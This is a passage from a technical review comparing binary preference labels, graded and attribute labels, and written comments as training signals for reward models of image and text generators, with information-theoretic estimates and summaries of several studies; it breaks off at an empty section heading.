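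Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences erodes visual reasoning. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained a backbone, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's human choices. Its accuracy on those preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Another backbone, SmolVLM2, similarly lost 6.7 points. They also found that HPSv3 scored 12.9 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as its backbone. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B instead, so this is not a clean comparison of the same model before and after training.

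They tried three ways to limit the damage during training:

- Changing fewer weights preserved slightly more visual reasoning, at some cost in preference accuracy.
- Averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not help.
- Removing the scoring layer and training the backbone's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this a good image of...?" preserved most of the visual reasoning, but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points.

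Changing the comparisons worked. Su and colleagues supplemented ordinary pairs, which have one prompt and two images, with CrossPairs, which have one image and two prompts. In the cup and book example, image B should score higher with "a red cup to the left of a blue book" than with "a blue cup to the left of a red book". Saturation can't explain this choice because both options use the same image.

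The mathematics makes this precise. Split the reward for image *x* and prompt *c* into *a*(*x*), the image's average reward over all prompts, and *m*(*x*, *c*), the part that depends on how the two fit together. For an ordinary pair, the gap is

[*a*(B) − *a*(A)] + [*m*(B, *c*) − *m*(A, *c*)],

and training can widen it through either bracket. For a CrossPair, *a*(B) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *m*(B, correct prompt) − *m*(B, wrong prompt). The loss can then fall only if the model gets better at telling which prompt fits the image. CrossPairs also compare rewards across prompts, so they can help to tie down the constants that ordinary pairs leave free, at least for the prompts they include.

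Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets of visual questions and captions, without collecting new human judgements. They made the wrong prompts by swapping attributes, reversing relations such as "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. They mixed these pairs with 119,765 of ImageReward's ordinary pairs and trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss and scoring layer.

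| Reward model | Accuracy on ImageReward's human choices | Average on visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B before preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, ordinary pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, ordinary pairs and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |

The effect of CrossPairs varied across the tests that make up the average. Compared with ordinary pairs alone, they raised accuracy on one counting test from 59.0% to 71.7%, which is higher than the original backbone's score, but lowered accuracy on one spatial-relations test from 78.9% to 74.5%.

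The visual tests have the same form as the CrossPairs, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the format. But adding CrossPairs also helped on ordinary pairs of generated images, raising agreement with human labels of which image followed the prompt better, from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose even on prompts about actions, which the CrossPairs did not target.

GenEval is a benchmark of prompts that ask for particular objects, colours, positions and counts, and the comparisons on it used the reward models to improve generators. In best-of-50 selection, the model trained with CrossPairs scored 64.5% with SD-Turbo and 78.1% with FLUX.1-Schnell. The best rival scores were 62.4% and 75.7%, and HPSv3 scored 62.4% and 75.5%. Su and colleagues report larger headline gains of 4.0% for selection and 5.5% for reinforcement learning, but these are averages over all the rival reward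 models.

Leaving out the CrossPairs made only a small and inconsistent difference when the reward model was used to select images, but a much larger one when it was used for reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% on GenEval after 50 rounds with the full reward model. With the reward model trained only on ordinary pairs, the generator's score fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. A reward model's blind spots may matter more when a generator trains against it than when the reward model picks from a fixed set of images.

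The results show that a much smaller model trained on far fewer human choices can beat HPSv3 on prompts that demand precise composition, but not that it predicts people's taste better. It was trained on ImageReward's training data, which helps on ImageReward's test set. On Pick-a-Pic, it scored 63.6%, compared with the 72.8% that Ma and colleagues report for HPSv3, although the test splits may differ.

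CrossPairs still have binary labels, with no explanation of why one prompt is better. To check whether the pairing mattered, Su and colleagues trained another version on the same visual data, formatted as ordinary questions and answers, alongside the human choices. It averaged 82.2% on the visual tests, 3.1 points below the CrossPairs version, and was 1.1 points worse on human preferences. At least some of the apparent weakness of binary labels therefore comes from the choice of pairs.

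Li and colleagues found something similar for text. They trained two scoring layers to prefer correct captions to incorrect ones, one using captions with obvious errors and the other using captions with subtle errors. They used CLIP to decide which errors were visible. The two layers had similar accuracy on a general benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points in detecting text that described things not in the image.

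### Labels for separate qualities

Attribute-level labels record which option wins on each quality, so they give more detail than a single choice but less than a written comment. For the cup and book, they would show that B wins on fit to the prompt and A wins on drawing, but not that the handle is bent. A reward model can learn from these labels by predicting a separate score for each quality, with the Bradley-Terry loss applied to each score.

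Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, explain that if the overall reward is a weighted sum of qualities, a single label favouring B pushes the model towards everything about B, including its worse drawing. Their method is for direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs without a separate reward model. During training, they give the generator labels showing whether each image won, lost or tied on each quality, so that it can learn from B's colours without also learning to draw bent handles. Training this way on only the pairs with conflicting qualities worked better than standard training on randomly chosen pairs.

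*Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of detail on generated paintings. The researchers worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes under seven headings, such as composition and colour. An AI agent used this scheme to label 10,277 paintings. Meng and colleagues then trained the image generator SDXL directly, again without a reward model.

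| Training signal | Bad attributes per image | Human Preference Score v2 |
|---|---|---|
| One average score | 5.84 | 0.265 |
| A good or bad label for each of the seven headings | 5.27 | 0.292 |
| Detailed good and bad attributes | 5.18 | 0.304 |

Moving from an average score to binary labels removed 0.57 bad attributes per image, while adding the detailed attributes removed only another 0.09. That further drop is weak evidence that detailed labels beat binary ones, because the same AI agent labelled the training paintings and counted the bad attributes in the results, over just 300 images. The binary condition also had a label for each heading, so it contained more information than one overall choice. The experiment doesn't test whether attribute labels would make a separate reward model more accurate.

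### Speed, scale and cost

A binary choice can take seconds, compared with minutes for detailed annotation such as RichHF-18K's. Users also make these choices during ordinary use. Ban and colleagues trained on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from anonymous generators. The votes covered more than 100 generators over 14 months. No dataset of written comments on images has approached this scale.

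Training on more choices can make a reward model more useful. Ban and colleagues saved versions of their reward model at several points during training and used each to train the same generator. An AI judge then compared each trained generator's images with the original generator's.

| Human choices used to train the reward model | Win rate of the trained generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
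| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first 100,000 choices brought most of the gain, though each result comes from a single training run. All four runs also used automated checks of whether the image followed the prompt. With the full reward model, trained on millions of votes, but no such checks, the win rate was only 50.7%. Ban and colleagues attribute this to votes rarely depending on some requirements, such as including every object the user asked for.

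Scalar reward models also take little compute to run, since they score an image in one pass through the network. Ban and colleagues generated and scored 1,152 images at every step of reinforcement learning. But scalar models can be less accurate than models that write out their judgements. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Li and colleagues' scoring layer on a 32-billion-parameter backbone reached 59.9%, while the same backbone reached 64.6% when it wrote out its judgements. Their scoring layer had learned from automatically altered captions instead of human choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing. *BaseReward* examines that effect by training different types of reward model on the same data.

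## How much information each kind of feedback carries

### Bits in a binary choice

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A pick from eight equally likely options has 3 bits, since three questions narrow eight options to one. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has only 0.81 bits, because it is easier to guess. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

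Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A binary choice has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it can't convey more than 1 bit about anything.

A binary choice usually conveys much less than 1 bit. Suppose that images A and B are equally likely to be the one most people would prefer, and that an annotator picks the preferred image 75% of the time. The uncertainty about which image is better is 1 bit before the choice and 0.81 bits after it, so the choice conveys 0.19 bits. An annotator who is right 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, and one who guesses at random conveys none.

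### Near-ties

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is close to a coin toss when the reward gap is small. The third column below assumes the learner knows the size of the gap but not which image has the higher reward. The last column gives the typical error in estimating the gap from 100 independent choices on the same pair.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better image | Information from one choice about which is better | Typical error in the gap after 100 choices |
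|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits | 0.47 |

A single choice between two images of nearly equal quality reveals almost nothing about which is better. Many such choices, however, measure the quality gap very precisely, because the better image's share of votes changes fastest when the gap is small. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 moves the expected share from 50% to 62%, but widening it from 3 to 3.5 moves it only from 95% to 97%. HPSv3 dropped pairs with split votes and so lost some of the best evidence about the size of small gaps.

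A label can also be hard to predict because the reward model hasn't learned which image people prefer. If the model rates both images as equally likely to be preferred, but 95% of people would pick the same one, a single label conveys 0.72 bits about which one that is. Developers who collect labels on the pairs where the model's predictions are least certain will get some of these informative pairs and some pairs on which people are almost evenly split.

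### Graded labels

Adding answer options such as "about equal" and "slightly better" raises the 1-bit ceiling. Three options allow up to 1.58 bits per answer, and five allow up to 2.32. Developers don't always use the extra detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for the language model Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but its developers merged the two strongest for training and discarded the rest.

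Liu and colleagues give each annotator's answer a value *z* between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". The loss for a pair is −*z* log σ(gap) − (1 − *z*) log σ(−gap), which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss when *z* is 0 or 1. Their only assumption about the labels is that the average of *z* over all annotators equals the share of people who prefer the first output.

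If 80% of people prefer one of two outputs, binary labels of 1 for that output and 0 for the other average 0.8, with a variance of 0.16. If people can also choose a tie, labeled 0.5, the labels can have the same average with 60% at 1 and 40% at 0.5. The variance is then only 0.06, because these labels are closer to the average.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded labels never lead to a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data, but it doesn't ensure higher accuracy. They therefore also ran experiments in which they used a large reward model to simulate labels for pairs of text answers, trained two small reward models on these labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark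 built from other data.

| Training labels | Accuracy, 1-billion-parameter Llama | Accuracy, 2-billion-parameter Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact simulated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On unused pairs from the training dataset, the type of label changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

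The simulated labels satisfy the assumption by design, but human labels may not. Someone who finds an image slightly better isn't estimating how many other people would choose it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the output. That would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's tastes instead of reporting their own.

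### Naming one fault out of eight

Suppose an image has exactly one of eight equally likely faults, such as a bent handle or a book of the wrong colour. The uncertainty about the fault is 3 bits. An annotator names the right fault 80% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other seven. After the comment, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the annotator is right. In the 20% of cases where they are wrong, any of the other seven faults could be present, which adds 0.2 × log₂ 7, or 0.56 bits. The comment therefore conveys 3 − 1.28, or 1.72 bits.

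This is about nine times the 0.19 bits from the binary choice, but the comment gives information about which fault one image has, whereas the choice gives information about which of two images is better. If the backbone already detects the bent handle, the comment adds no information about the image. If the learner hasn't learned how much people mind a bent handle, the comment may not reduce the uncertainty about the choice between A and B.

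The figure also depends on how many faults we list. With 64 possible faults and the same 80% accuracy, the comment would convey 4.08 bits. We therefore can't use the ratio of the comment figure to the choice figure to predict a gain in pairwise accuracy.

### From one pair to new pairs

The length of a comment is an even worse guide to how much information it carries. If an annotator picks at random among 16 ways of writing "B is better", the wording adds 4 bits of entropy to the text but no information about the images.

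A detailed and correct comment may still help with only one pair. For example, "The handle comes loose at the bottom" describes image B, while "Wrong colours matter more than a bad handle" describes how the person judges, so it applies to every pair where one image has wrong colours and the other has a bad handle. Comments of the second kind are especially useful because reward models have to score outputs that nobody has compared.

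*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a robotics example of how a reward model can learn a shortcut. Someone wants a robot to pick up a box large enough to store toys, but every comparison pairs a large red box, which the person prefers, with a small blue one, so the model can learn to reward color instead of size.

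Suppose annotators always choose a large red box over a small blue one, and size and colour are equally likely explanations at the start. Even a million of these choices convey 0 bits about which explanation is correct, because both predict the same choices. The sentence "because it is large", if true, conveys the 1 bit needed to tell them apart. A comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would also convey up to 1 bit. A written reason is most valuable when the available pairs can't separate the explanations and developers don't know which other pairs to collect.

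Hwang and colleagues represent the robot's movement and the written reason as vectors. Their method splits the reward into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training uses the first part to explain the person's choice and discourages use of the remainder for this, though the remainder can still hold information about the task that the person didn't mention. In simulated tasks, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the two methods it was compared with when conditions differed from training. One of those two also received the written reasons, so the result depends both on having reasons and on how a method uses them.

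*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combines text with binary labels by having annotators name qualities in their own words and pick the better robot movement on each. Choices on five qualities can convey up to 5 bits, though less if the same movement tends to win on all of them. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an input, so it can apply what it learned about that quality to new pairs.

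### A theorem on rationales

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, calculate how much a rationale reveals about a preference between two text answers. Their theorem uses three variables:

- *S* is the prompt and the two answers. Given *S*, the person prefers the first answer with probability *q*.
- *Z* is the answer the person actually prefers.
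- *R* is the answer that the rationale supports. It matches *Z* with probability β.

The gain from the rationale is I(*Z*; *R* | *S*), the mutual information between *Z* and *R* for someone who has already seen the prompt and answers. The formula gives these values:

| Reliability of the rationale | Gain when *q* = 0.5 | Gain when *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| β = 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 0.07 bits |
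| β = 1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

Just and colleagues call these three regimes uninformative, moderately informative and maximally informative. The gain is zero when β is 0.5, because the rationale then matches the preference no more often than chance. It is also zero when *q* is 0 or 1, because the prompt and answers already determine the preference.

The rationale's 0.19 bits in the table match the figure for the annotator who was right 75% of the time because the theorem treats the rationale as a second vote. The theorem ignores any information in a rationale such as "the colours are swapped" beyond the preference a click would record. In ordinary reward model training, the data already include the label, so a rationale that only repeats it adds no information.

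Another theorem in the same work gives upper limits on the generalisation error, the difference between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Without rationales, the limit grows with how much the model learns about its training prompts and answers beyond their labels. With rationales, two quantities replace this one: the information in the rationale beyond the label, and what the model learns from the prompts and answers beyond both the label and the rationale.

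Just and colleagues assume that these two quantities are small, and they only partly justify the second assumption. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions. These assumptions also exclude many useful critiques, because a critique that names a fault and its location contains a lot of information beyond the label. In the theory, the model also receives a rationale as input when it predicts a preference, whereas a reward model scoring a new image would have no human rationale.

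The experiments are more encouraging, though they trained language models without a separate reward model. A language model wrote the rationales after seeing which answer was preferred, and the trained models learned to produce them. On one dataset, reaching a win rate of about 60% over the starting model took about 3,000 pairs with rationales and about 9,000 without.

Just and colleagues then deliberately damaged the rationales. A model trained on rationales shuffled so that none belonged to its pair won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%. Shuffled rationales were probably worse than none, because the model trained without rationales lost by a much smaller margin. General rationales also raised performance faster than detailed ones, which is further evidence that more text doesn't mean more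 useful information.

### How many attempts feedback can save

Another way to value feedback is to count the attempts it saves. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives written feedback on its actions but never sees its reward. The agent considers many hypotheses, each a description of the task that determines the reward for every action. It learns by discarding those that the feedback contradicts.

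Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its "transfer eluder dimension". This is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward could still surprise an agent that has read the feedback on all the earlier ones. When the dimension is low, feedback on a few actions is enough for the agent to work out the rewards of the rest.

Their main example is a solution with *L* steps and *m* options for each step. The last column leaves out constant factors.

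| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | For 4 steps with 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | *m*^*L* | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | *m* × *L* | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 4 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

Adding a fifth step multiplies the first figure by ten but adds only ten to the second. However, the comparison uses a reward that gives no information until every step is right. A person's choice between two flawed attempts can reveal partial progress, so the table is weak evidence of how much written feedback would outperform binary choices.

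Putting feedback into words doesn't by itself make it more informative. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent guesses the outcome of a coin toss and reads "match" or "miss", which conveys no more than a reward of 1 or 0 would. A message that the coin seems to favour tails could convey more.

The theory makes three assumptions:

- The agent can work out the reward of any action under a given hypothesis.
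- It can tell how well a hypothesis fits the feedback.
- On average, no hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that assign different rewards. The comment "The handle is bent" may not meet this condition, because people with opposite preferences could both write it. The theory is about choosing actions, so it gives a reason to expect that diagnosing faults saves effort, but it doesn't estimate how much a reward model would benefit.

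### Feedback as a choice among options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes binary choices and natural-language feedback in one framework. In both cases, a person chooses from a set of options and tends to pick the one that best serves their wishes. To learn from the choice, a robot needs to know the options and a "grounding function", which links each option to robot behaviour. If the behaviour linked to an option has reward *r*, the person chooses that option with probability proportional to *e*^(*kr*), where *k* is larger for people who choose more reliably.

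For a binary choice, the options are the two outputs, and with *k* = 1 the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For an instruction, the options are all the instructions the person could have given, and each represents the behaviours that fit it. A choice among *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. That is 1 bit for two outputs and about 10 bits for a thousand possible comments, but someone who writes the same comment every time, such as "looks nice", conveys no information.

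The options a person passes over also carry information. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to. Similarly, if an annotator complains only about the colours, that is some evidence that they care less about the bent handle, unless they didn't notice it. Jeon and colleagues caution that a learner doesn't observe these options and may assume the wrong ones, which can make its conclusions worse.

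They also suggest asking for whichever type of feedback has the highest expected information gain, the mutual information between the person's answer and the reward function. This measures all feedback on one scale, unlike the 0.19 and 1.72 bits above, but it requires a good model of how people answer. In the environments they tested, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were best at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later. Comments and choices might complement each other similarly, with comments identifying the qualities that matter and choices showing how people trade them off.

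### Misread, missing and mistaken comments

All this assumes that the learner can interpret what people write. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) examines what happens when it sometimes can't. A user has *K* hidden requirements, drawn from a list of *H* candidates. If the learner can only detect that a guess is wrong, its search grows with *H*. If it can also extract a missing requirement from an informative comment with probability *p*, and never extracts a false one, the search grows with *K*/*p*.

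With 3 requirements and 60 candidates, *K*/*p* is 3.75 when *p* is 0.8. When *p* is 0.05, it rises to 60, the total number of candidates, and the advantage disappears. In a code-guessing game of the same size, naming the violated requirements cut the average number of candidates tested from 51 to 18 and raised the success rate from 74% to 99%.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of extraction errors, using simulated feedback on film recommendations. They replaced some of the extracted requirements with wrong ones and compared two learners. One tested each requirement on further recommendations before adopting it, while the other adopted requirements immediately.

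| Requirements replaced | Success with testing | Success without testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Testing made the learner much more robust, although errors still hurt it. Developers of reward models could similarly check whether the reasons people give predict their choices on other pairs.

Such problems reduce the information in the eight-fault example. If the learner misreads 20% of the comments, reading each as naming one of the other seven faults at random, the information falls from 1.72 bits to 1.07. If the annotator instead leaves the box empty half of the time, regardless of the fault, it falls to 0.86.

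People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped text answers, participants fluently justified choices they hadn't made. Suppose people who compare the toy boxes name their real reason 80% of the time. Then "because it is large" conveys 0.28 bits about whether size or colour decided the choice, instead of the 1 bit it would convey if they were always right. If they are right half the time, it conveys no information.

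### Reducing a comment to a label

Developers often convert comments into labels, because the standard Bradley-Terry loss has no place for text. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. If *W* is what the annotator wanted, *C* is their comment and a program computes the label *L* from the comment alone, then

I(*W*; *L*) ≤ I(*W*; *C*).

Anyone who has the comment could compute the label, so the label can't contain information about the annotator's wishes that the comment lacks. The same limit applies to scores, summaries and checklists made from the comment.

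In the eight-fault example, suppose four faults concern fit to the prompt, four concern drawing, and a program keeps only the category from each comment. The category is correct 89% of the time, because a comment that names the wrong fault can still name one in the right category. The category conveys 0.49 bits about the fault, compared with 1.72 bits for the full comment. If the learner needs only the category, discarding the rest of the comment loses no useful information, because the full comment also conveys 0.49 bits about the category.

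The inequality doesn't apply to a choice that the annotator makes separately. Someone who describes the faults in both images and then clicks on B also shows that the colours outweighed the handle. The inequality also doesn't show that comments are better for training, since a reward model may learn more from a simple label than from text it can't use well. A language model given both the images and the comment may produce a better label than the comment alone would allow, because it can also use information from the images and what it has learned about people in general.

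Similarly, a model that writes a rationale for a recorded choice, as in Just and colleagues' experiments, can suggest reasons that people often have for preferring such an answer. But it can't recover a particular annotator's reason unless the choice and the two answers reveal it.

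## Turning written comments into preference pairs

Developers can use written comments to train an ordinary scalar reward model by first turning them into preference pairs. A person comments on one output, a model revises the output to address the comment, and the developers record the revision as preferred to the original. This record has the same format as a binary choice, so developers can use the usual loss unchanged, and the comment is not part of the reward model's input.

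If someone writes "the handle is bent and comes loose at the bottom" about image B of the cup and book, an image editor can produce a new version, B′, with a sound handle. This pair can be more informative than an ordinary one, because if the editor changes only the handle, no other difference can explain the preference for B′.

If the editor also raises the saturation slightly whenever it repairs a fault, the more saturated image will be the preferred one in every pair. The reward model could then learn to reward higher saturation instead of the repair.

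The conversion also leaves out the relative importance of faults. A comment on image A gives the pair A′ and A, and a comment on image B gives B′ and B, but neither pair shows whether wrong colours matter more than a bad handle. The data-processing inequality also implies that the editor can't recover a wish the annotator didn't express.

Finally, the label assumes that the revision is better, but nobody has checked. *LikeThis!*, a tool for feedback on apps, takes a user's comment and a screenshot, generates several improved versions and lets the user pick one. The tool is meant to help users send developers better suggestions, but the same step could confirm the labels for a reward model. In its developers' tests on interface designs, GPT-Image-1 fixed the problems significantly better than three other image models, so the quality of the pairs can depend on which model makes the revisions.

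### How much the comment contributes

The clearest measurements of the comment's effect come from text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of AI-written summaries of Reddit posts. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of each summary and estimated which one best addressed the comment. People compared the revisions with the original summaries, with ties counting as half a win.

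| Revision | Win rate over the original | Fixed the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five written with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

A single revision with the comment exceeded 50% by 13.9 points, but asking the model to try again without a comment accounted for 9.4 of those points. The comment made the model much more likely to fix the right thing, but about half of the revisions still did not fix it. If developers labelled all of these revisions as preferred, many labels would be wrong, and many others would be right for reasons unrelated to the comment.

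Scheurer and colleagues also asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence without changing anything else. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 made exactly the requested edit 38.5% of the time, and no smaller model exceeded 8.2%. Current models are far better at such edits, although they can still misinterpret a vague comment.

Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 directly on the best revisions rather than making pairs from them. This method is known as training on refinements. With 5,000 examples, the resulting summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. The researchers got better results from binary choices, by training a reward model on choices between summaries and using it to select the best of 64. This beat every fine-tuned model but required generating 64 summaries each time. Combining the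 two methods, by selecting from 64 summaries written by the model trained on refinements, raised the win rate to 50.8%, so training on refinements evidently improved the summaries in a way that selection alone didn't.

Annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to choose between two summaries and 182.5 seconds to write a comment. Writing an ideal summary from scratch took only 13 seconds longer than writing a comment.

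An earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), had suggested that far fewer comments could be enough. It used 100 comments and reached a 51% win rate over human summaries. But those summaries, which Reddit users had written of their own posts, were easier to beat than the ones paid annotators wrote for the later study. The researchers had also written the comments themselves, often stating what the summary should include. With more varied comments from hired annotators, 100 examples produced a model worse than the one that wrote the original summaries.

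### Apple's designer study

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, a study from Apple (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026), tested the full conversion on visual output. The language model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote code for web pages from short descriptions, and designers and the reward model judged screenshots of the pages. For each description, the language model generated 32 pages, and UIClip, an existing model for judging interfaces, selected the best eight. This removed obviously bad pages so that designers could give subtler feedback.

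The 21 professional designers had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

- **Ranking:** choose the better of two screens, or the better starting point if both are poor.
- **Commenting:** write a list of comments on one screen.
- **Sketching:** draw boxes or points on one screen and attach a comment to each.
- **Editing:** change the screen directly in a design program called Sketch.

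Each ranking here is a binary choice, so it is already a preference pair. For comments, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B the page's code and the list of comments, had it rewrite the page, and labelled the new version as preferred to the original. They did the same for sketches, but also gave the model the code for the element that overlapped most with each drawn box. For edits, they paired the designer's version with the original, so no model had to interpret the feedback.

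To check the labels, six members of the research team chose the better screen from each pair in a sample, giving 695 judgements in all. They didn't know which screen the designer's feedback favoured or how the researchers had collected that feedback.

| Feedback | Examples | Average time for each | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
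| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Edits | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% |

The researchers agreed with the designers' rankings no more often than chance, partly because the filter had removed the easy comparisons and left many pairs of similar quality. With the other three methods, every pair included a deliberate improvement, so the agreement rates reflect how different the two screens were as well as how carefully designers judged them. When the pairs came from comments, the researchers still favoured the original screen in 43% of judgements, which suggests that the rewritten screens were often no better.

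The method from the last section gives a rough way to weigh speed against agreement. A label that matches a researcher's choice 76.1% of the time conveys about 0.21 bits about that choice. Multiplying the information per label by the number of examples gives about 13 bits for edits, 10 for sketches, 2 for comments and 0.2 for rankings, despite the rankings' fifteenfold advantage in number. These totals treat the examples as independent and the researchers' taste as the target, so only the large differences mean much.

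### Training on the designers' pairs

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of feedback, using the same design each time. It takes a screenshot and a description and returns a number. All four began as a version of UIClip that had not learned from human choices, and the researchers trained only the last layer. The loss for each pair was

max(0, *m* − (*s*_preferred − *s*_rejected)),

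where the two *s* terms are the screens' scores and *m*, the margin, was 0.01. If the preferred screen is ahead by 0.004, the loss is 0.006. Once it is ahead by 0.01 or more, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the scores apart. (An earlier version of the paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would train the model to prefer the rejected screens. The latest version has it right.)

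Because the designers had seen only the best pages, the researchers mixed in pairs that were drawn from all 32 candidates and labelled by UIClip. These made up about half of the training examples. Every reward model trained for 100 steps of 32 pairs, so about 1,600 of its examples came from the designers' pairs. On average, it saw each edit 25 times but each ranking only 1.5 times.

To train the generator, the researchers next had it write 32 pages for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, and the reward model scored screenshots of the pages. They paired the highest-scoring page for each description with a random one from the same 32. They then used an algorithm called ORPO to make the generator more likely to write the higher-scoring page and less likely to write the other. The designers' comments therefore influenced the generator indirectly, through rewritten pages, a reward model and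 a second set of pairs.

Six members of the research team compared pages from six versions of the generator: the original, one trained with the unmodified UIClip, and one for each kind of designer feedback. They made 405 comparisons without knowing which version had made each page.

The version trained on sketches did best, followed by the one trained on edits, and both beat the original generator. Training on comments or rankings didn't improve the generator and may have made it slightly worse, although neither decline was statistically significant. The difference between sketches and edits wasn't significant either. With only about 27 comparisons for each pair of versions, the study could detect only large effects.

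The unmodified UIClip also improved the generator, without any feedback from the designers. The reward models trained on comments and rankings started from UIClip, so training on those labels apparently weakened some of what it already did well.

Wu and colleagues then used the sketch-trained reward model on two other generators, a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder. Both improved, and the judges preferred the trained Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025. The 181 annotated screens account for only part of this result, since Qwen3-Coder was already better than the sketch-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder before this training.

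### Why sketches helped and comments did not

The drawn boxes may have helped the revising model find what to change, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but they also changed what designers wrote. With boxes, designers made specific requests such as "make this text larger". Without them, they tended to make broader criticisms that are harder to act on, such as that a screen had poor information hierarchy. They also made more comments per screen when sketching, 2.7 instead of 1.9, and annotated 19% more screens. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from marking the location and how much came from more specific comments.

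The weak result for comments may also be due more to the revising model than to the comments. Qwen2.5-Coder had made the faulty pages itself, and the researchers expect stronger models to produce better revisions. They didn't include pages revised without feedback, so it is unclear how much more the comments or sketches helped than simply asking the model to try again. In the summary experiments, revising without feedback brought most of the improvement.

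The study compares four ways of collecting pairs. Every version of the reward model trained on pairs, so the study doesn't test whether a reward model can learn from text directly. It also doesn't show that binary choices are useless for visual output, because the designers made only about a thousand choices, all between screens that had already passed a quality filter. With millions of votes on a much wider range of images, Ban and colleagues' reward model did improve a generator.

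Giving each method the same amount of designers' time is a fair way to decide how to spend a budget, but it doesn't show whether one edit is worth more than one sketch, since there were nearly three times as many sketches as edits. The judges also all belonged to one research team. They couldn't deliberately favour a method because the source of each page was hidden, but they may share tastes that other designers or users don't, and their judgements determined both the agreement rates and the final result.

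### Corrections by hand

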